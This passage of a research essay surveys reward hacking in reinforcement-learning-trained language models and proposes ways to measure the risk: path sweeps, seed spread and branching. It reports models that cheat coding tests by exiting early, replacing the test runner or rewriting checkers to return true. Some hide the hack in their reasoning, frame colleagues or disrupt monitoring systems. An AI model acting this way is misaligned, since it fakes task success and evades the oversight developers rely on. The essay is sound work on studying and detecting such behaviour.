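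A real dip can occur when half a hack is useless. Suppose the loophole takes two steps, finding the hidden answers and then copying them, and a mixture of hacking and real work earns nothing. If the policy chooses the hack independently at each step with probability $q$, then

$$J=0.7(1-q)^2+q^2$$

The reward falls from 0.7 to 0.41 before it rises to 1. From an honest start, small steps that increase the reward lead away from the loophole, even though the complete hack earns the highest reward.

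This dip disappears if the second step can depend on the first. A policy that always finishes what it started earns $0.7+0.3q$, which rises steadily with $q$. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) similarly prove in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that the policies earning at least a given reward form one connected set, provided that policies can set their actions separately in each situation and that every policy keeps returning to every situation.

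Their path between two policies mixes the shares of time that the policies spend taking each action in each situation. The average reward at any point on the path is the weighted average of the rewards at the two ends. The same path works for every reward function, including the one the designers really want. So on the way from an intended policy to a loophole that earns more proxy reward, the proxy reward can rise steadily while the true reward falls steadily.

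Zeng and colleagues extend the theorem to neural networks whose first hidden layer has at least twice as many units as there are situations. For a language model, every possible beginning of an answer is a separate situation, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion situations from two-token beginnings alone. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out dips in networks of practical size, which have to share weights between situations.

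A penalty for departing from the original model can also keep a policy from adopting a loophole that earns more reward. With the usual KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy in the two-action example multiplies the original odds of hacking by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. If those odds are one in a million and $\beta$ is 0.1, hacking remains very rare. If $\beta$ is 0.02, the best policy hacks 77% of the time. Training may still take a long time to reach that policy, because the penalty doesn't make the model try the loophole sooner.

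### Language models that learned to hack

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained language models on coding tasks from the company's own training environments. The models could pass the tests by cheating, for example by exiting the program early with a success code. Some models learned about the hacks from their prompts, and others from synthetic documents used in earlier training. Models that began to cheat also behaved badly in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks.

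Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and programming-contest problems. They removed problems that a stronger model could solve on its first attempt, which made training more efficient but probably also widened the gap in reward between hacking and honest work.

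When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack for most KL penalty strengths. The researchers also trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, with no hints in the later prompts. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models also learned to hack when the researchers combined the documents with the hints.

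The hacks and their rewards were the same with and without the hints. This is consistent with a loophole that provides no usable gradient until the model tries it, although the experiment didn't isolate exploration as the cause.

Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment with six tests and averaged the results. Two runs of Olmo 7B that differed only in their seed during reinforcement learning both learned to hack from the documents, and their average misalignment rates were 12.8% and 10.0%. The first run had a higher rate than the second on a test of whether the model would frame a colleague (65% against 39%), but a lower rate on a test of whether it would disrupt a monitoring system (4% against 10%). Runs of the same model that both earn high training reward can therefore behave quite differently elsewhere.

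Some of this misalignment may have other causes. The documents alone raised the average misalignment rate for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b before any reinforcement learning. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment when given the same training with the hacks disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned in the hacking runs than in the runs with the hacks disabled.

The model's stated reasoning varied too. Two Olmo 7B models trained with different KL penalties hacked at similar rates, but the one with the stronger penalty concealed the hack in its reasoning much more often. Their average misalignment was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 4.3%. There was only one run at each setting, so the penalty might not have caused the difference in concealment.

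Another 2026 experiment trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of hackable coding tasks, with no documents, no hints and no KL penalty. Both models learned to hack by trial and error. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The hacking carried over to some new tasks, but misalignment on the Anthropic tests stayed close to zero. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted the monitor, but it had also done this before training.

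| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Anthropic's own coding environments | Programming-contest problems | Many kinds of software task |
| Hacks available | Three | The same three | Many, some specific to one problem |
| How models found them | Hints or documents | Hints or documents | Trial and error |
| Misalignment elsewhere | Strong and consistent | Uneven, about 2% to 15% on average in the hacking runs listed | Close to zero |

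The three experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results diverged. The documents might have taught models to associate hacking with bad character, or training on a varied set of hacks might teach separate tricks instead of a general disposition. The last experiment may also have used too little training to produce a broader change. GPT-OSS and Kimi can both become broadly misaligned through supervised fine-tuning, so neither is immune.

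None of these experiments measured the reward on a path between two trained models either. During training, one Olmo 32B run learned to hack, fell to almost zero reward, and then learned to hack again more reliably. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this. The model hacked before and after the drop, so low reward during training doesn't by itself mean that a model is changing from one strategy to another.

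### Sharp maxima

If a hack works only when its details are exactly right, a small change to the policy should reduce the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often corresponds to sharp maxima of this kind. They measured sharpness by making 32 separate random changes to a policy's parameters and recording the largest fall in proxy reward.

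Their argument assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. If the proxy gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, it must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. For a reward model trained on human preferences, they show that its error exceeds the smallest possible error by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. $P$ is the share of answer pairs that are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, and $L\delta$ is the most that their true rewards can differ. If $K=3$, $L\delta=0.5$ and $P=10\%$, the excess error is at least 0.022.

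The label swap doesn't refute this, because the argument adds a premise about the true reward. But the premise is hard to check for language models, because it requires a measure of distance between answers, and changing a single digit can make a correct proof wrong. The proof linking sharpness in parameters to sharpness in answers also assumes continuous actions with random noise, while language models output words.

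The experiments support the link in some settings. In one, a small language model solved school maths problems and another model judged its answers. Without any penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization, which penalizes steep slopes by maximizing

$$J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

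In a related run with a smaller model, the slope of the reward became steeper as hacking set in.

A hack that works reliably needn't be sharp, though. In the two-action example, the slope is about 0.002 both at $w=-5$, where the policy almost always works honestly, and at $w=5$, where it almost always hacks. The slope is steeper between these points, and if $\gamma$ exceeds about 17, the penalty creates a dip there even though $J$ has none. The dip could then keep a policy on the side where it started, whether honest or hacking. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima, although they didn't observe this.

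### The direction of training

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's parameters move during training. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training and found its dominant direction, which accounts for the most change in the layer's output.

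They then compared these directions at steps 20 and 80, using a similarity that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a run that didn't hack, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a hacking run, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity was below 0.1 in some layers. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees between the two directions, and 0.6 to about 53 degrees.

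But ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so the comparison spans the period in which the model started using the hack. Learning any new strategy might change the direction of the updates just as much. A useful control would be a run that switches between two legitimate ways of solving the problems.

The proposed remedy first trains the model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies in those trusted directions. The rank is the number of these directions.

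| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization only delayed the hack here, perhaps because this loophole is a flat maximum or because the penalty needed different settings. Trusted directions look much better, but the table may cover too little training. Based on the reported batch sizes, two passes take about 190 steps, and Deng and colleagues report that the rank-10 version avoided hacking only until about step 200. The rank-1 version avoided it for at least 400 steps. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and didn't compare the trusted directions with random ones, so slower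 learning might explain part of the delay.

Neither this study nor the work on sharpness measures connectivity. Sharpness depends only on the reward near one policy, so it can't show the reward between that policy and another. The change of direction describes the route training took, but not the reward along a straight line between a clean model and a hacking one. Training can turn through a right angle without losing reward, as on the curved path from the cow detector to the pasture detector.

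## Measurements that would inform reward-hacking risk

Studies of reward hacking have mostly followed one model through training or examined small changes to its weights. A reader's forum comment on *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracing hacking along a path between two models instead. The paper describes language models fine-tuned on 1,073 examples of low-stakes hacks, such as padding a poor answer with the polite phrases that a grader counts. The models then hacked in new settings, and one tried to cheat in 94% of its chess games.

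### From a base model to a reward hacker

The proposal takes the base model $\theta_0$, the fine-tuned hacker $\theta_H$ and the straight line between them:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_H$$

The experimenter bends the line, if necessary, to keep the loss on ordinary instructions low along its whole length, then measures hacking and general capability at many values of $t$. The commenter first wanted a more balanced dataset, with a task that rewards avoiding something for every task that rewards including it. If hacking persisted after that change, the commenter expected hacking to rise smoothly along the path while capability stayed about the same.

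A co-author of the post replied that they were confused about what the experiment was meant to measure. The confusion is understandable, because a model's answer probabilities change continuously with its weights, so any path from a model that rarely hacks to one that often does must include some gradual change. The two models also perform equally well only on ordinary instructions, since the base model never trained on the hacking examples. A low-loss path between them would show that a model can learn to hack without losing ordinary ability, but testing the hacking model's capability would show that too.

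A more useful pair would be two models trained on the same tasks, one honest and one hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies nearly the right set of models: a base model, one trained by reinforcement learning without access to the hack, and one trained with access. It compares the internal directions that represent three concepts in these models. In both trained models, the directions had a similarity of at least 0.99 to those in the base model, so they don't distinguish the honest model from the hacking one.

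As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the proposed experiment, although Taylor and colleagues have released the fine-tuned weights of one of their models, Qwen3-32B. The path between backdoored image networks is one precedent. Among language models, *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) traces a safety score along random directions from a model and along the line between two models. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) takes similar measurements between models made safe by different methods, all of which were linearly connected. On the way from a weaker method to a stronger one, the success rate of attacks fell gradually while accuracy on clean inputs held steady. Unwanted behaviour therefore changed along a line without a barrier, but that behaviour was vulnerability to attacks rather than reward hacking.

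### Probe sets

All five measurements below depend on a probe set. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) shows one way to organize it, with 3,200 programming problems for training, 450 for calibration and prompt development, 450 for checking the model during training and 449 for the final test. The separate final test set matters because the loophole rate will be too low if it is measured on the same probes used to choose a checkpoint or a point on a path.

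The rate also depends on how much work the loophole takes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in a file system at six levels of difficulty and gave each of five models 30 attempts per level. Two of the models hacked every time at the easiest level and never at any harder one, so a probe set with only the harder levels would have made both look safe. Thirty attempts without a hack are also weak evidence of safety, because a model that hacks 9% of the time would produce no hacks in about one of every 17 sets of 30 attempts.

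### The loophole rate along a path

The first measurement is of the training loss and the loophole rate $h(t)$ at many points along a path between two trained models. It requires the models, their training data and a probe set. The result matters most when someone might use a model from the middle of the path, as in weight averaging.

Suppose a developer wants to average the four-weight cow detectors $(1,1,0,2)$ and $(-1,-1,2,0)$. Both have $ab=1$ and $cd=0$, so both compute $x_1$ and have a loophole rate of zero. On the straight line between them

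$$ab+cd=(1-2t)^2+4t(1-t)=1$$

so the training loss is zero the whole way. But the average of the two is $(0,0,1,1)$, the pasture detector. Between about $t=0.15$ and $t=0.85$, the network gets beach cows wrong. Trained networks will rarely line up this neatly, but the example shows that two clean endpoints and no barrier aren't enough to clear the average.

The estimated risk of averaging two models should go up if the loophole rate rises at low-loss points between them. It should go down if the rate is near zero along the line between every pair of candidate models, but an average of three or more models lies off those lines and needs its own test.

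A curved path is harder to interpret than a straight line because the result depends on the data used to find the path, as the backdoor experiments showed. A straight line can also mislead if the measured points are too far apart. Measuring only at every quarter of the line would have missed the small accuracy peaks that Kiss and colleagues found near its ends, and it could also miss a peak in the loophole rate.

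The choice of score can make the same change look gradual or sudden. On the line from $(1,1,0,1)$ to $(0,1,1,1)$, the output for a beach cow falls steadily, but a loophole rate based only on the output's sign jumps from 0% to 100% at the midpoint. Juneja and colleagues found that at points between two trained BERT models that relied on word overlap, the loss on HANS improved considerably, but accuracy didn't consistently improve with it.

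Extending the line beyond the fine-tuned model can also help. Soligo and colleagues found that some models trained with too weak a KL penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but became generally misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned part of the weights, so the unwanted behaviour was already present but too weak to show.

### The barrier when some of the data separate the solutions

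The second measurement adds probes, labelled with the intended answers, to the training data and measures the loss of the mixture along the straight line. In the cow detector, let a share $p$ of the photographs have independent $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, while the rest still have $x_1=x_2$. The target is always $x_1$. The loss becomes

$$L_p=(1-p)(ab+cd-1)^2+p\,\big[(ab-1)^2+(cd)^2\big]$$

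On the line from $(1,1,0,1)$ to $(0,1,1,1)$, $ab=1-t$ and $cd=t$. The first term is zero and the second gives

$$L_p=2p\,t^2$$

If 1% of the photographs are of the new kind, the pasture detector has a loss of 0.02. The slope at that end is 0.04 per unit of $t$, so the loss falls as the network moves back towards the cow detector. There is still no barrier between the two solutions, but their losses are no longer equal.

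The other pair, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$, responds differently to the same data. At the midpoint $ab$ and $cd$ are both one quarter, so

$$L_p=0.99\times0.25+0.01\times\big(0.5625+0.0625\big)\approx0.254$$

Subtracting 0.01, the average of the two end losses, leaves a barrier of about 0.244, compared with 0.25 before the new photographs were added. The photographs gave the two solutions different losses but barely changed the barrier between them.

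So the end losses and the slope are more useful here than the barrier. The estimated risk should fall if the loophole end has a clearly higher loss and the slope there leads towards the intended solution, provided the separating data will be part of training. A rise between two honest models that appears only when the probes are included is a warning. The line between $(1,1,0,2)$ and $(-1,-1,2,0)$ had zero training loss, but it has a barrier of 0.02 at its midpoint when $p=0.01$.

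The size of these numbers depends on $p$, the share of probes in the mixture, which the experimenter chooses. When $p$ is small, the average loss on the mixture can also be low even if the loss on the probes is high. If the average is at most $c$, the probe loss can be as high as $c/p$. With $c=0.001$ and $p=0.01$, that allows a probe loss of 0.1. Tian and colleagues expect a low-loss path for a full dataset to stay below the same threshold on each part of it, but the loss on a part that makes up 1% of the data can be up to 100 times that threshold.

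Plotting the training loss and the probe loss separately avoids both problems. Lubana and colleagues did this for image networks. They call two networks mechanistically connected along a path only if both do well on every altered version of the data and the path has no barrier on any version. None of their paths between cue-using and cue-ignoring networks, including the curved ones, met this definition. Any barrier still needs the checks for alignment, normalization and confidence before it is interpreted as a difference in behaviour.

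### The spread across training runs

A third measurement drops the path and asks how much the loophole rate varies among networks that all fit the training data. It needs one training recipe, several runs with different seeds and data orders, and the same probes for every run. Some of the variation comes from the limited number of probes, so the spread between runs is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2\approx s^2-\frac{\bar h(1-\bar h)}{m}$$

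where $s^2$ is the variance of the measured rates, $\bar h$ is their average and $m$ is the number of probes per run. If ten runs average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points on 200 probes each, the probes account for about 2 points and the real spread is about 4.5.

A high average hacking rate across runs raises the estimated risk of the recipe, and a wide spread means that a test of one run is a poor guide to the next. If every run has a low rate, the estimated risk falls, but only slowly as more runs are tested. If none of five runs hacks, up to 45% of runs could still do so, at 95% confidence. That limit is 26% after ten runs without hacking, and it takes 59 such runs to get it below 5%.

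An average across seeds can hide two distinct groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned pretrained image models with five seeds each, which changed only the order of the data. In the two setups that generalized best, most seeds did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that language models with consistent training loss across seeds either settled on a rule for unfamiliar sentences or kept oscillating between rules. For an oscillating run, the measured rate depends on when training stops, so one checkpoint isn't enough.

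Results can also vary much more across models than a first demonstration suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested how well five training runs predict when hacking begins in other runs of the same recipe. They recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems with built-in loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers hack. For each of eight recipes, they ran ten seeds and used five to predict the median onset in the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average. One recipe had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached the onset, in which case the researchers record the last step. Without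 that recipe, the average error is 27%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) points out that error bars built from individual evaluation samples can understate the variation between runs, and it repeats its comparisons with each run counted once. With five runs per condition, there are 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five, so the lowest possible p-value in its two-sided test is 2/252, or about 0.008. With two runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value would be 2/6, or about 0.33.

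Randomly changing the weights produces more low-loss networks with less compute than training from different seeds, but training might never reach those networks. In the five-weight detector, random changes would produce networks that get beach cows wrong because of $e$, which training never moves. Training from different seeds shows which solutions training produces, but it can miss a solution that exists, just as the learning-rate schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* missed the narrow one.

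### Where further training leads

Developers usually train a model further, so a fourth measurement is how the loophole rate changes when training continues from both the honest and the hacking model. The estimated risk rises if the honest model starts using the loophole more, or if the hacking model keeps using it despite training on data meant to correct it, and falls if neither happens.

The cow detector with $p=0.01$ shows the good outcome. At $(0,1,1,1)$ the gradient of the loss is

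$$(-0.02,\ 0,\ 0.02,\ 0.02)$$

so training increases $a$ and reduces $c$ and $d$. With very small steps, the network starts to get beach cows right after about 27 units of training time. With a tenth as many separating photographs it takes about ten times as long. The cow detector $(1,1,0,1)$ already has zero loss and doesn't move.

Training gets stuck when it starts from $(0,0,1,1)$. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$ and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so both are zero on every batch. Training lowers $c$ and $d$ slightly and stops at a loss just under 0.02. But if $a$ and $b$ start at 0.01, the network gets beach cows right after about 130 units, and the loss falls toward zero. The straight line has a barrier of 0.244 in both cases, so the barrier can't be used to predict whether training will get stuck. If a model doesn't move during training, it should be trained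 again from slightly altered weights before anyone calls it stable.

In reinforcement learning, the slow start is a bigger problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to teach Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to hack through reinforcement learning. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. A short continued training run from an honest model could easily have shown no hacking.

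The starting rate isn't enough to predict the onset either. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found that a model that hacked more before training could reach the onset later than one that hacked less. For the same starting model, the onset also changed with the learning rate, the number of answers sampled per problem and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first made the onset earlier. So did sampling more answers, presumably because the model found rare hacks sooner. The continuation therefore has to use the same training recipe that the developer will use.

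The measurement should also continue past the point where the main task stops improving. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, when the narrow task had almost converged. A change in the rate may also come from some superficial feature of the new data, as with the apparent realignment that Rao and colleagues traced largely to answer length.

A hacking rate alone may not show that the kind of hack has changed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, and its hacking rate peaked at about 60%. It hacked by changing the target number in its solution file to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model needed supervised fine-tuning first, then peaked at about 96% by rewriting the checking function so that it always returned "true". The larger model hacked 96.3% of the time when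 it always output the most probable next token, but 85.0% when its tokens were sampled at random from its probabilities.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

The fifth measurement looks for the point in training after which the final loophole rate no longer depends on chance. It adapts the copying test by Frankle and colleagues, but compares the finished copies by their loophole rates instead of their barriers, starting from checkpoints at several steps $k$:

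$$R(k)=\frac{\text{variance of final rates among branches from step }k}{\text{variance of final rates among independent runs}}$$

A value near 1 means the outcome is still open at step $k$, and a value near 0 means it is practically settled.

The model's hacking rate at a checkpoint can be quite different from the final rates of branches trained from it. Suppose a model hacks on 2% of probes at step 100. If five branches finish at 88%, 90%, 91%, 93% and 95%, the outcome was settled before the behaviour was visible, and the estimated risk for that run should be high. If they finish at 0%, 1%, 3%, 85% and 90%, the test at step 100 is of very little use for predicting how the finished model will behave.

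*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a careful version of the procedure for language models. Each branch keeps the saved weights and the optimizer's running averages, with no new warm-up. It then reshuffles the remaining data in blocks, so that both branches have seen the same data whenever they are compared. Otherwise, the branches could differ because one had seen more examples of the loophole. A separate run with a different initialization serves as the reference.

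In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness altogether. They copied a network, slightly changed the weights of one copy and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, but the same change later in training was not.

Pretrained networks were far more stable than untrained ones, but more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable in some language models. This goes against Kirk's suggestion that longer pretraining should make fine-tuning runs more alike. The evidence is indirect, because Kwok and colleagues measured barriers, distances and internal similarity, not behaviour on probes. Measuring barriers and loophole rates in the same branches would show whether they settle at the same time. If they did, the barrier could serve as an early warning.

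The result can mislead when there are few branches, since three branches can agree by chance even when the outcome isn't settled. It also applies only to the rest of the planned training, because a later stage with new data or a new reward can make the outcome uncertain again.

### Testing the final model directly

Studying paths may seem unnecessary, because anyone with a probe set can measure the loophole rate directly on the finished model.

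The objection is right for a model that nobody will change again. The direct test gives the number that matters, and measuring a path or barrier doesn't improve on it. Even with weight averaging, the developer can compute the average and test it. The line between the models is useful mainly when the developer hasn't yet chosen how much weight to give each model, or wants to know how much a small change in that choice could raise the loophole rate.

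Direct testing also has better tools for measuring very rare hacks. Researchers at EleutherAI use importance sampling, which draws answers from a source that hacks more often than the model and then scales the count down. If a hack is 1,000 times more likely from that source, each one counts as a thousandth. To get natural-looking hacks, they fine-tune a copy of the model on exploits and give the copy's reasoning to the original as the start of an answer. The method underestimates exploit rates by orders of magnitude early in training, so it is better for detecting a trend than for certifying a low rate. But it addresses a problem that a path sweep would also have, since sampling a few hundred answers at each point would miss a one-in-a-million hack.

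A direct test only gives information about models that already exist. If it finds no reward hacking, it doesn't show whether later fine-tuning will lead the model to use the loophole, or whether the same recipe with another seed would have produced a model that does. The third, fourth and fifth measurements address those questions, and none of them needs a path between two models. The case for measuring paths is therefore narrow and rests mostly on averaging.

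None of the five measurements can find a loophole that nobody has thought to probe. If the cow detectors rely on the photographer's watermark and every probe keeps the watermark, the measured loophole rate will be zero at every seed, every branch and every point on the path. Comparing many low-loss models on unlabelled inputs can help a little, because inputs on which they disagree are good places to look for an unknown cue. But if all the models learned to use the watermark, they will agree, and the comparison won't reveal it.

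### Which to run first

The runs by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva can help compare how much compute the designs in the table need. Training their 4-billion-parameter model once took about 49 GPU-hours on average. The designs are illustrative, and the GPU-hours leave out the compute needed to run the probes.

| Order | Measurement | Example design | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Further training from each end | Two models, each trained for another 20% of a run | 20 GPU-hours |
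| 2 | Spread across runs | Ten seeds | 490 GPU-hours |
| 3 | Loophole rate along a straight line | 21 points, 450 probes each | None |
| 4 | Branching | Five branches from each of five checkpoints | 735 GPU-hours |
| 5 | Barrier on training data plus probes | 21 points | None |

Further training is the first measurement to make because it takes a fraction of the compute of a full training run and imitates what a developer is likely to do next. One continuation is only one sample, so it is worth repeating with two or three different data orders.

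Measuring the spread across runs takes far more compute, but without it we can't know whether any of the other results would hold for another seed. A simulator may reduce the compute needed. *SimHack* fitted one to ten runs of a smaller model, which took about 133 GPU-hours, and predicted the median onset for the larger model with an average error of 11%. The 133 GPU-hours don't include measuring how the larger model behaves before training. For that, the paper sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about 17 times as many answers as an average training run generated. Fewer might be enough, but the paper doesn't test this.

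The sweep along a straight line needs no training and only 9,450 answers. It ranks third because it informs few decisions, but a developer who plans to average models should do it first. Branching could be the most revealing of the five measurements for understanding how hacking develops, but branching from the five checkpoints in the table, evenly spaced from the start of training, takes as much computing as 15 full runs. It makes more sense to do this after runs with different seeds have shown a wide spread, because if all runs end up alike there is little to explain.

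Measuring the loss barrier between the two solutions comes last, even though it takes little compute. The losses of the two solutions already show which one the separating data favour, and briefly continuing training shows whether it can reach that solution.
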